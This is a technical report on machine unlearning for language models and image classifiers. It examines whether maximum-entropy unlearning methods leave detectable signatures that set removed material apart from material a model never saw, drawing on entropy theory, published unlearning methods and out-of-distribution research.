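# Can maximum-entropy unlearning be told apart from real ignorance?

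## Entropy, removed material and unseen material

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Part of the demand for it is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes legal pressure as a strong driver of the field. Retraining the model without the disputed material would settle most cases, but this costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper edits.

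Maximum-entropy unlearning edits a model so that, where it once answered confidently, it spreads its probability evenly over every possible answer, as though it had no idea. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for language models, and similar methods already existed for image classifiers. This report examines how closely such a model resembles one that really has no idea. It covers whether someone inspecting the model can detect that something was removed, whether any traces reveal anything about what it was, and whether people or automated tests mistake the result for ordinary ignorance or for knowledge.

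### Output distributions and entropy

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). A language model does the same over its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens (words and pieces of words) from which it composes text. Given "The author was born in", it assigns every token a probability of coming next, and these probabilities make up the output distribution. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. When all the logits are equal, each of the K options has probability 1/K, and the output is uniform.

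Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, ranges from zero, when one option has all the probability, to log K, when the probability is spread evenly over K options. For a question with four options the maximum is 1.39 nats, while a model that puts 97 per cent on one option and 1 per cent on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17. For a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens the maximum is about 11.8 nats. An entropy figure therefore means little without the number of options. A value of 1.39 nats is complete uncertainty on a four-option question, but over a whole vocabulary it is equivalent to an even split between four tokens.

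A language model produces an answer one token at a time, with a probability distribution over possible tokens at each step. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of the tokens in "The author was born in Lisbon" follow from grammar or from the question. The fact is in the knowledge token, "Lisbon", and an average over the sentence can easily hide what happens there.

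Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are correct. Calibration does not require knowledge. A model that puts 25 per cent on each of four options and picks at random is right about a quarter of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a network trained only on handwritten digits. Softmax has no option for "none of these", so the network still divides its probability among the ten digits. Methods for detecting OOD inputs look for signs that these probabilities mean little, and a flat output is an obvious candidate.

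A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular item was in its training data. It usually relies on models fitting the items they trained on better than similar items they did not. After unlearning, the same kind of test can also be used to guess whether the item was in the material the developer removed. Unusually low confidence on the item may be a sign that it was.

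### The retrained model as the standard

Unlearning research divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should be kept. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes forget sets made up of scattered individual records and others that contain everything from one user, class or topic. The usual standard of success is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, so that model is really ignorant of the forget set.

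*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes the comparison exact using a condition from privacy research. Two procedures are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set of possible results, the probability that one procedure's result is in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that the other's is, plus δ, and the same holds with the two swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, no test can tell the procedures apart. The condition compares distributions of models because training is partly random, so two retraining runs on the same data give somewhat different networks. For the same reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a population of retrained models as its reference.

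Such a comparison is rarely possible with language models, but TOFU, a benchmark Maini and colleagues published in 2024, allows an approximate one by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. Researchers fine-tune one model on all of them and another on all but the forget set. The second model substitutes for the retrained model and takes less compute to produce. *Co-LMLM* (2026) explains that TOFU's main score is a statistical test of whether the unlearned model differs from that substitute on the forgotten examples. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success, but the test can miss a real difference, especially in the smallest TOFU task, where the forget set has only 40 questions.

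Yuan and colleagues doubt that the retrained model is a usable target. Few people can afford to retrain a large model, nobody can reliably find every passage in a huge corpus that bears on a given subject, and nobody can predict what the retrained model would write, since its output is free text. They also object to how TOFU's substitute for the retrained model behaved. When asked about authors it had not been trained on, it invented plausible answers. For example, it said that one author's father, a civil engineer in the data, was a renowned makeup artist. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed its answers to 74 per cent of the forget-set questions as hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues think unlearning should avoid this behaviour, and they prefer maximum entropy partly because it is well defined.

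Maximum-entropy targets do not depend on the rest of the training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) explains that two different training sets can produce the same model, yet retraining on each without the same forget set can produce models that are far apart. A procedure that uses only the trained model and the forget set must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot match both retrained models. A uniform target is an extreme case because it is the same whatever else the model has learned. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that changing a model's outputs may serve many practical purposes, but is unlearning only if the result approximates the retrained model under a stated measure of distance.

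### Retained, removed and never seen

A model may have learned and kept a piece of material, the developer may have applied a removal method to it, or it may never have been in the training data. A test for missing knowledge only has to separate retained material from the rest, but a test for removal has to separate removed material from unseen material, and both may produce high entropy. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which tries to identify the classes a classifier has unlearned, uses a criterion that assumes low entropy on data the model has seen and high entropy on data that is either unseen or unlearned. This criterion can separate forgotten classes from remembered ones, but it could not show whether an unfamiliar item had ever been in the training data. For that, an examiner needs a signature, meaning any measurable difference between a model that had the material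 removed and one that never saw it.

"Removed" describes what the developer did, but the information may well remain in the model's weights. Ren and colleagues separate methods meant to eliminate the knowledge from methods that leave it in place and only keep it out of the output. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, warns against judging by whether the target answer has disappeared. The model may be making up another answer, or it may be refusing to answer while the knowledge is intact.

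A model can also show the effects of an attempt to remove material it never learned, because developers do not always know what a model has memorised. *Confess What You Know* (2026) studied removal requests that mixed memorised data with data the model had never seen. It used gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. The unseen data caused most of the damage to the model's other abilities, even though there was nothing to erase.

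### Removing an example and removing knowledge

Suppose a photographer asks for one picture of a cat to be deleted from a classifier's training data. A classifier retrained without that picture has still seen thousands of other cats, and it will probably recognise this one with high confidence. Judged against that retrained model, the correct output after removal is a confident "cat", and a uniform output would be a sign of interference. The correct behaviour is different if the request covers every cat. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) follows the usual division for classifiers between forgetting a random subset of the examples and forgetting a whole class.

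The boundary is harder to draw in text because the same fact may appear in many documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tested the removal of single Wikipedia articles and sorted the facts in them by whether a retrained model could still recall them. A fact counted as recalled if the ratio of the correct answer's likelihood to that of plausible wrong answers was above 1. Facts that appeared in several sources should survive the deletion of one article. Facts that appeared in only one article were either unique, meaning the retrained model could not predict them, or inferred, meaning it still got them right, presumably from shared knowledge or the next-closest article. Not having seen an article therefore implies ignorance only of its unique facts.

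*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes removing an entire concept as significantly more complex than removing separate facts. Its test set uses niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, because facts about them have fewer connections to the rest of the training text than facts about something like Harry Potter.

### Why a uniform distribution looks like ignorance

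Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gave the name "principle of indifference" to the older idea that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one over another. One of the unlearning measures that Yuan and colleagues take from TOFU applies this principle. A model gets the best forgetting score when it assigns equal probability to the right answer and a set of similar wrong answers, on the reasoning that a model without the knowledge could not rank one above another.

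Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, defended a more general rule, the maximum-entropy principle, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with what one knows, because it "assumes the least" about everything else. His example is an impurity atom that may sit at any of several sites in a crystal. Measurements show a moderate preference for some sites, expressed as an average of 0.3 for the cosine of a quantity that depends on position. Jaynes maximises the entropy subject to that average and obtains probabilities of the form exp(λf(x_i))/Z, the same form as softmax, where f is the cosine, λ sets how strongly the probabilities depend on f, and Z makes them add up to one. He then uses the distribution to estimate the average of the squared sine. A uniform distribution would give 0.50, and the weak constraint lowers the estimate only to 0.48. If the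 measured average had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09. With no constraint except that the probabilities add up to one, λ is zero and the distribution is uniform, so the principle reduces to indifference when one knows nothing.

A distribution is uniform only relative to a particular list of options. Keynes imagined a person who knows nothing about the size or population of countries. For that person, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if the person compares the British Isles with France directly, the two are equally likely. Seidenfeld (1986), in *Entropy and Uncertainty*, showed that the maximum-entropy principle has the same problem, since its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities even when every empirical constraint is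 met. Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, replied that this dependence can be avoided in many cases, though not all, by distinguishing between the ways people apply such a distribution. The philosopher of science John Norton goes further than Seidenfeld. In *Problems for Probability*, he argues that complete ignorance should give "exactly one of two coins shows heads" the same support as each of the two ways it can happen. No probability distribution, including the uniform one, can do this, because the probabilities of the two ways add up.

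Both difficulties arise in language models. Someone who does not know where an author was born still knows that the answer is a place, and probably that large cities are more likely than villages. Suppose that 1,000 of the 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary can begin a place name. Spreading probability evenly over those 1,000 gives an entropy of 6.9 nats, well below the maximum of 11.8. A model at the maximum would give them a combined probability of less than 1 per cent, and the rest would go to punctuation, verbs and fragments of computer code. The division into tokens is also an arbitrary result of engineering. If the output is uniform at every step, a town whose name takes two tokens is 128,000 times less likely than a town whose name takes one.

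Yuan and colleagues justify the uniform target by comparing it with a randomly initialized model, which can only guess because it has no information about the forget set. But that model has no information about English either. A model that has never read one author's biography lacks far less, and the constraints it learned from the rest of its training keep its output from being uniform.

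## How training pushes outputs towards maximum entropy

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones the developer wants. The ordinary loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Maximum-entropy unlearning keeps that loss for the retain set, but for the forget set it uses a loss that is smallest when the output is uniform. An examiner looking for a signature needs to know which tokens of a passage the forget-set loss covers, and how many of the possible next tokens it pushes towards equal probability at each point, because methods differ in both.

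### Uniform outputs in image classifiers

The idea of training a network towards a uniform output is older than its use in unlearning. Classifiers tend to be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried to correct this by fine-tuning trained classifiers on ordinary images and on a large collection of unrelated images, the outliers. The ordinary images kept the usual loss. For the outliers the loss was the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output:

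H(U; P) = −(1/K) Σ log p_i

The outlier term is smallest when all K classes have probability 1/K. Its weight was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

Hendrycks and colleagues then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier not used in training. Their detector treated an input as out-of-distribution if its highest class probability was low. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the outliers also flagged 34.9 per cent of the ordinary images. After outlier exposure, the figure was 9.5 per cent. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could even detect emojis as outliers. The choice of training outliers mattered, however. When they were images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

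A flat output on an unfamiliar image is weak evidence of unlearning, because the developer may have trained the classifier to respond this way to everything unfamiliar.

*Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to unlearning. A "student" network starts as a copy of the trained model and learns to reproduce the output probabilities of two "teachers". On the retain set it copies the competent teacher, which is the original model. On the forget set it copies the incompetent teacher, an untrained network with random weights. *Neural Machine Unranking* (2024), which builds on this scheme for search engines, argues for it over imitating a retrained model because imitation gives the developer no control over the forgetting. Chundawat and colleagues also proposed a score for forgetting that doesn't require a retrained model, so people can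 still check a model after its release.

An untrained network's predictions are only roughly uniform, because its random weights slightly favour some classes. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) averages the predictions of several untrained networks, then applies a further correction because even the average can be biased on particular data. Training with an incompetent teacher may also leave traces inside the network that cannot be seen in its outputs. *RULER* (2026) tested a version of the method on tabular data, using a random teacher for the forget set and the true labels for the retain set. The resulting model passed the tests of its outputs, but when the forget set was 1 per cent of the data, its internal representations of the forgotten records were further from those of the retained records than under any of four other unlearning methods.

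### The maximum-entropy loss for language models

Yuan and colleagues also take a randomly initialised network as their model of ignorance, but in practice they leave out the network and train directly towards the uniform distribution. For a passage of T tokens the loss is

L = (1/T) Σ_t KL(P_t ‖ U)

where P_t is the output distribution at token t and U gives probability 1/K to each of the K tokens in the vocabulary. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. At a single token, with the subscript t dropped:

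KL(P ‖ U) = Σ p_i log(p_i / (1/K))

= Σ p_i log p_i + Σ p_i log K

= log K − H(P)

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to one. The vocabulary size fixes log K, so reducing the loss is the same as raising the entropy. The loss is zero for a uniform output and reaches its maximum, log K, when the model is certain of one token. The formula does not depend on which token is correct, so the forget set only supplies the contexts in which the model should become uncertain.

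The loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for outliers equals log K + KL(U ‖ P), which reverses the order of the distributions in KL(P ‖ U). Both divergences are smallest when P is uniform, but a token with a probability near zero adds almost nothing to KL(P ‖ U), while it can make KL(U ‖ P) grow without limit.

Most earlier methods for language models applied the forget loss only to the answer. Yuan and colleagues also apply it to the question, and found that leaving the question out made performance on the retain set less stable. The full training loss is α times the maximum-entropy loss plus the ordinary loss on the retain set, with α set to 0.1 in their main tests on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. The retain loss is meant to stop the uncertainty from spreading to the rest of the model's language.

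This method flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary at every token of a forgotten passage, including tokens that carry no facts. A model trained on no text about an author would still give "in" a high probability after "The author was born". If the training fully succeeded, the unlearned model would give "in" the same probability as a semicolon. An examiner could check for this without knowing where the author was born.

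The effect is visible in generated text. One TOFU question asks what the parents of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa did for a living. After one pass through the training data, the model still recited the original answer word for word. After the second pass it produced run-together fragments of English, and after later passes it produced a jumble of several alphabets. Asked to name another author's books, the finished model repeated a single Cyrillic letter, while a network with random weights repeated the Portuguese word "depois". Such repetition can occur even when the distribution is almost flat, because if the software always picks the most likely token, it can pick the same one every time even when that token is only slightly more probable than the rest.

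Yuan and colleagues prefer meaningless output to a retrained model's invented answers, partly out of concern about legal disputes. Someone who asked for removal and then sees a wrong answer about themselves cannot tell whether the unlearning caused it or the model just makes things up. Other people may believe the wrong answer, and the person may have to reveal the truth to correct it. A string of meaningless characters contains no claim about anyone, but it is conspicuous, and the developer's precisely defined target gives an examiner a precise pattern to search for.

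### The test on real people

Models learn about fictitious authors in a short round of fine-tuning, so Yuan and colleagues also tested their method on knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They chose 20 real people whom Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned a lot about. The forget set contained 20 questions about each person, with the model's own answers. The retain set covered another 20 people, and the researchers used 20 more only to measure the damage to knowledge about similar people.

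Their score for forget efficacy is one minus the average of five measures of remaining knowledge: word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of the correct answer, how unequally the model treats correct and similar incorrect answers, similarity to its output before unlearning, and whether the output implies the correct answer. Maximum-entropy unlearning raised forget efficacy from 0.30 to 0.93 and lowered the utility score for the people kept aside, which combines similar measures, from 0.61 to 0.49. Gradient ascent with the same loss on the retain set raised forget efficacy to 0.90 but lowered utility to 0.24. It also cut the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 51 per cent to 7 per cent, while maximum-entropy unlearning cut it only to 49 per cent.

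The flattening may not be the main cause of the fall in utility to 0.49. In separate runs, Yuan and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small additions to the weights. Fine-tuning on just the 20 retained people, with no unlearning, lowered utility to 0.48.

The output was not exactly uniform either. After unlearning in the main test, the average probability of the tokens in a correct answer was 0.0017, more than 200 times the 1 in 128,000 that a uniform output would give them. This shows that training can stop well short of its target and still produce a high score for forgetting. It does not show that the facts survived, because a few easily guessed tokens could account for much of the average.

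### Why gradient ascent can lower entropy

Gradient ascent reduces log p(y), the log-probability of the original answer. It has no stopping point, because log p(y) can fall forever, and it doesn't specify where the lost probability should go. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may go to a synonym. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities as p(y) approaches zero, each one's probability approaches its original value divided by 1 minus the original p(y), so the most likely of them gains the most.

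Suppose a vocabulary has only five tokens, and the model is completing "The author was born in".

| Token | Before | After gradient ascent | After full flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Lisboa | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Porto | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Madrid | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| KL(P ‖ U) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0 |

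Gradient ascent has eliminated "Lisbon", but the model now gives its top answer a higher probability than before, and that answer is "Lisboa", the Portuguese name for the same city. The entropy has fallen from 0.99 to 0.79 nats, so the maximum-entropy loss, which is log 5 minus the entropy, has risen.

If anything, assuming fixed ratios understates the problem. A gradient step that reduces log p(y) lowers the target's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. "Lisboa" would therefore pull further ahead of "Porto", at least if training changed the logits directly rather than through shared weights.

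Entropy can also rise. If "Lisbon" had started at 0.96 and each of the others at 0.01, removing it would have left four equally likely options and raised the entropy from 0.22 to 1.39 nats. The result depends on how the model's remaining probability was spread over the other options, so the signature of gradient ascent is harder to predict than that of a method with a uniform target.

### Constrained entropic unlearning

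*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) introduces primal-dual unlearning (PDU), which keeps the uniform target but changes both the loss and how training protects other knowledge.

The new loss from Yuan and colleagues is meant to deal with vanishing gradients. The gradient measures how strongly training pushes on each logit, and under ordinary entropy losses it becomes very small as the output nears uniform. For the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, the gradient for logit z_i is p_i − 1/K. If one token out of 128,000 is twice as likely as each of the others, the gradient on its logit is about 0.000008, so training hardly moves it. With the new loss, the gradient is p_i(log p_i + H), or about 0.00001 in this case.

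PDU works directly on the logits. At each token of the answer, the loss is the squared gap between the highest logit and the average logit:

L = (max_k z_k − (1/K) Σ z_k)²

In the same case the gap is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and the gradient on the leading logit is about 1.4, which is more than 100,000 times stronger. This gradient also reaches zero at the minimum, where all the logits are equal, but it shrinks in proportion to the gap and is not divided by the size of the vocabulary. Most of the gradient falls on the token with the highest logit. In the five-token example, training would push "Lisbon" down until it was level with "Lisboa", then push both down towards "Porto", and continue until no token stood out.

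The gap also limits how confident the model can be. Entesari and colleagues prove that if it is at most δ, no token can have a probability above

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−Kδ/(K − 1)))

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a gap of 1 limits the highest probability to about 0.002 per cent, while a gap of 10 allows almost 15 per cent. A developer can therefore use the gap to check how flat the output distribution has become.

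Protecting other knowledge usually means adding the forget loss and the retain loss together with fixed weights. The developer then has to guess weights that will remove enough without damaging too much. PDU sets a limit instead. It minimises the forget loss on condition that the retain loss stays below (1 + α) times its original value, where α is the proportional increase the developer is willing to accept. To enforce the limit ε, training minimises

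forget loss + λ(retain loss − ε)

and adjusts λ along the way. After a warm-up period with λ fixed, each update of the weights is followed by an update of λ. If the retain loss is above the limit, λ goes up and protecting other knowledge becomes more important. If the loss is below the limit, λ goes down, though never below zero, and training can concentrate on forgetting.

Entesari and colleagues tested PDU on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, removing a tenth of the benchmark's authors. Utility rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and their own score for forgetting rose from 0.01 to 0.96. Fluency, as rated by a language model, fell from 9.9 to 7.7 out of 10, which they attribute to incoherent answers about the removed authors. The constraint applies only to the loss on the retain examples, so it does not guarantee every kind of performance. In a test with BBC news articles and Llama 2 7B, the score for retained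 knowledge fell from 0.56 to 0.40.

Like the method of Yuan and colleagues, PDU flattens the probabilities across the whole vocabulary, including grammatical words, but its loss covers only the answer. An examiner should therefore expect the model's predictions to be fairly normal through a question about a removed author and to flatten where the answer begins.

### Flattening only the likeliest tokens

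Zhai and colleagues consider most of this flattening unnecessary. A model nearly always picks its next token from a small group of likely candidates, and if it gets the first few tokens of a name wrong, it will not produce the rest. Their method, PALU (prefix-aware localized unlearning), treats three kinds of token differently.

It begins by having a language model mark the spans of each answer that contain sensitive facts. In the TOFU forget sets these make up between 25 and 28 per cent of the tokens, on average. At the first three tokens of each span, PALU takes the 5,000 tokens that the original model ranked highest and pulls their logits towards a common value c:

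L = (1/5000) Σ (z_i − c)²

A KL term keeps the distribution for tokens outside the sensitive spans close to that of the original model. Training applies no loss to the rest of each span.

Zhai and colleagues chose these settings by experiment. Flattening only the most likely token almost destroyed the model's utility, while flattening the entire vocabulary improved forgetting little compared with flattening 5,000 tokens and took more computation. They set c to the average logit over the whole vocabulary because they found a strictly uniform target too disruptive.

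If PALU flattened the top three tokens of the five-token example, with c fixed at the average of the starting logits, "Lisbon", "Lisboa" and "Porto" would each have a probability of 0.29. "Madrid" would have 0.11 and "the" 0.04. The entropy would be 1.43 nats, against a maximum of 1.61. The top three tokens would be equally likely, but every city name would still be more likely than "the", with even "Madrid" about three times as likely.

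In a real vocabulary, pulling the top 5,000 logits down to the average would put them below any lower-ranked logits that were above average. The most plausible continuations would then have equal logits, and some less plausible ones would rank above them. Training may never get that far, but if it did, someone who could read the logits could look for this distinctive pattern and use it to identify the tokens that the original model had ranked highest.

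PALU leaves an examiner much less to find outside the removed fact itself. The model should predict grammatical words as it did before, so a sentence about a removed author should read normally until it reaches the fact. The later tokens of a long name may be a weak point, because the loss doesn't penalize the model for completing a book title when someone supplies the first three tokens.

### Flattening combined with refusals

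*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds flattening into reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Its method, KARU, starts from a model that has already learned to refuse questions about the forget set. Software that recognises names in text then identifies the knowledge tokens. In RWKU, a benchmark about real people, knowledge tokens make up less than 10 per cent of a typical answer. A single reward for the whole answer would mostly affect words that carry no facts, so KARU rewards each token separately.

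Xu and colleagues derive the rewards from the retrained model. The gradient of the KL divergence between the current model and a retrained one has the same form as the gradient used in reinforcement learning, if the reward for a token is

r = −log(p_current / p_retrained)

Since they have no retrained model, they keep only the sign of the reward. They assume a retrained model would give the knowledge token a lower probability than the current model does, so its reward is −1. They also assume the ideal model would refuse, so tokens that belong to a refusal get +1. All other tokens get zero. For questions about retained knowledge, they swap the two rewards.

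These rewards have the same weakness as gradient ascent, because the probability taken from one name may move to a related one. KARU therefore adds a second term that raises the entropy at knowledge tokens. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that the model's predictions are less concentrated for invented facts than for memorised ones. To save computation, they calculate the entropy over only the 50 or 100 most likely tokens. The maximum entropy is 3.9 nats over 50 tokens and 4.6 over 100, so the term doesn't push outputs close to the 11.8 nats of a uniform distribution over the full vocabulary.

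Xu and colleagues measured how much the model's answers on RWKU still overlapped with the correct ones. With one of their two training algorithms, adding the entropy term to the token rewards lowered this score from 27.7 to 24.0. The score fell further, from 39.0 to 26.8, on prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts. The complete method also trains the model further on retained questions that resemble the forgotten ones, which improved retention but raised the score on the extraction prompts to 32.5.

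KARU changes the model's predictions much more at knowledge tokens than at the words around them. On questions about the novelist Stephen King, the divergence from the original model was 1.13 nats at knowledge tokens and 0.22 elsewhere, and it was concentrated on the first token of each name. The flattening applies only where the model writes a knowledge token in its own answer, which it may never do in response to a direct question. When Xu and colleagues asked where King was born, the model replied, "That is not something I was designed to know about Stephen King." Training rewards confident refusals like this one, so entropy is low at the start of the answer. To see the flattening, an examiner would probably have to write the beginning of the answer, "Stephen King was born in", and read the probabilities for the next token.

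## What models output on material they never saw

A flat output is evidence of removal only if a model that never had the knowledge would have answered differently. That model's answers depend on its training data and any later fine-tuning. Researchers first studied the question in image classifiers, where the outputs are easiest to measure.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave classifiers inputs from outside their training data and recorded the highest class probability in each output. They used the AUROC to measure how well this probability separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

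| Training data | Unfamiliar input | AUROC | Average highest probability | Uniform output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% | 10% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% | 1% |
| News stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 95% | 47% | 2.5% |
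| Film reviews, good or bad | Product reviews | 95% | 62% | 50% |

The classifiers tended to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs were mostly far from uniform. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With ten classes, if nine logits are equal and the tenth is 3 higher, the tenth class gets 69 per cent of the probability.

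Moderately low confidence could mean that an image is unfamiliar or just that it is hard. When the CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified familiar kinds of photographs, its average confidence was 80 per cent, not much higher than the 72 per cent it gave to scenes that fit none of its classes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring each output by its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which worked about as well as using the highest probability. Yuan and colleagues minimise the same divergence in maximum-entropy unlearning. If the unlearning succeeds, a detector that uses either score should rate the removed material as more unfamiliar than most material the model never saw, unless the developer has also used something like outlier exposure. Such detectors are common. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the highest probability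 as a general-purpose baseline that was still not easy to beat.

Some unfamiliar inputs make a classifier more confident. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

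When every pixel value in an image is multiplied by a growing number α, the input eventually stays in one linear region of the network, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. If a two-class network's logits are 1.0α and 0.9α, the class with the larger logit gets a probability of 73 per cent when α is 10 and more than 99.99 per cent when α is 100. Hein and colleagues showed that the confidence approaches 100 per cent for almost any starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the region.

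Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks. The logits of these networks are sums of terms that fade with distance from each training example, so they all approach zero far from the data, and the output approaches 1/K for each class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes giving ReLU networks an extra "none of these" class. This class dominates the original ones far from the training data, so the output there is confident rather than uniform.

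### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern in the kinds of unfamiliar input that classifiers are likely to meet in practice. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach one fixed prediction, whatever the input. This prediction is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input:

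f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here the y_i are the N training labels, L is the loss, and argmin selects the prediction f with the lowest average loss. For a classifier with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, let q_k be the share of training examples in class k. If the network always outputs the distribution p, its average loss is

−Σ q_k log p_k = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The best constant output therefore gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

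Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets: the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, household and office objects, animals, non-living things, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on shifted versions of this data, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and skin images of patients from other countries. They measured how unfamiliar the test inputs were by training a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The classifier scores 0.5 when it can't tell the two sets apart and 1 when it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions, and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

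Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number along with a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted variance rose, as the optimal constant solution requires. This counts against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make all of a network's outputs smaller. Smaller outputs would flatten any classifier's probabilities, but they would also have lowered the variance in these networks.

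Kang and colleagues explain this by how the network processes its inputs. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector called the bias. After training, the weights respond mainly to a small number of directions, which largely match those of the features that training inputs produce. The features of an unfamiliar input lie further outside these directions, so the multiplication shrinks them, and the effect builds up through the later layers. The biases do not depend on the input, so they do not shrink, and they end up determining most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if the signal from the input were zero at a late layer, leaving only the biases, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

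They also proved parts of this for a simplified class of deep networks. In these networks, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

The pattern has exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits with an adversarial attack, which changes pixels to increase the classifier's error. These images were further from the training data than ordinary test images, but the predictions moved away from the constant solution and the features became larger. The network that estimated age from faces reverted to the constant when the images were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they contained scattered bright and dark pixels, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar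 input can therefore produce a confident answer if it contains patterns that the network responds to. Feature size probably also explains the theorem of Hein and colleagues, since scaling up an image's pixel values makes its features larger.

### When the constant is uniform

The optimal constant solution is uniform only if the classes are balanced. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class, so a network that has fully reverted to it gives each class a probability of 10 per cent, which is also the target of maximum-entropy unlearning. In a balanced image task, a network could therefore give the same output for an extremely unfamiliar input as for one it has successfully unlearned.

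Many practical datasets are unbalanced. Suppose that 90 per cent of the images in a medical dataset show harmless moles and two kinds of cancer make up 5 per cent each. A classifier that ignored its input would output 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which has an entropy of 0.39 nats. Real ignorance would therefore look like fairly high confidence that the mole is harmless. A uniform output, which has the maximum entropy for three classes (1.10 nats), would be a sign of interference.

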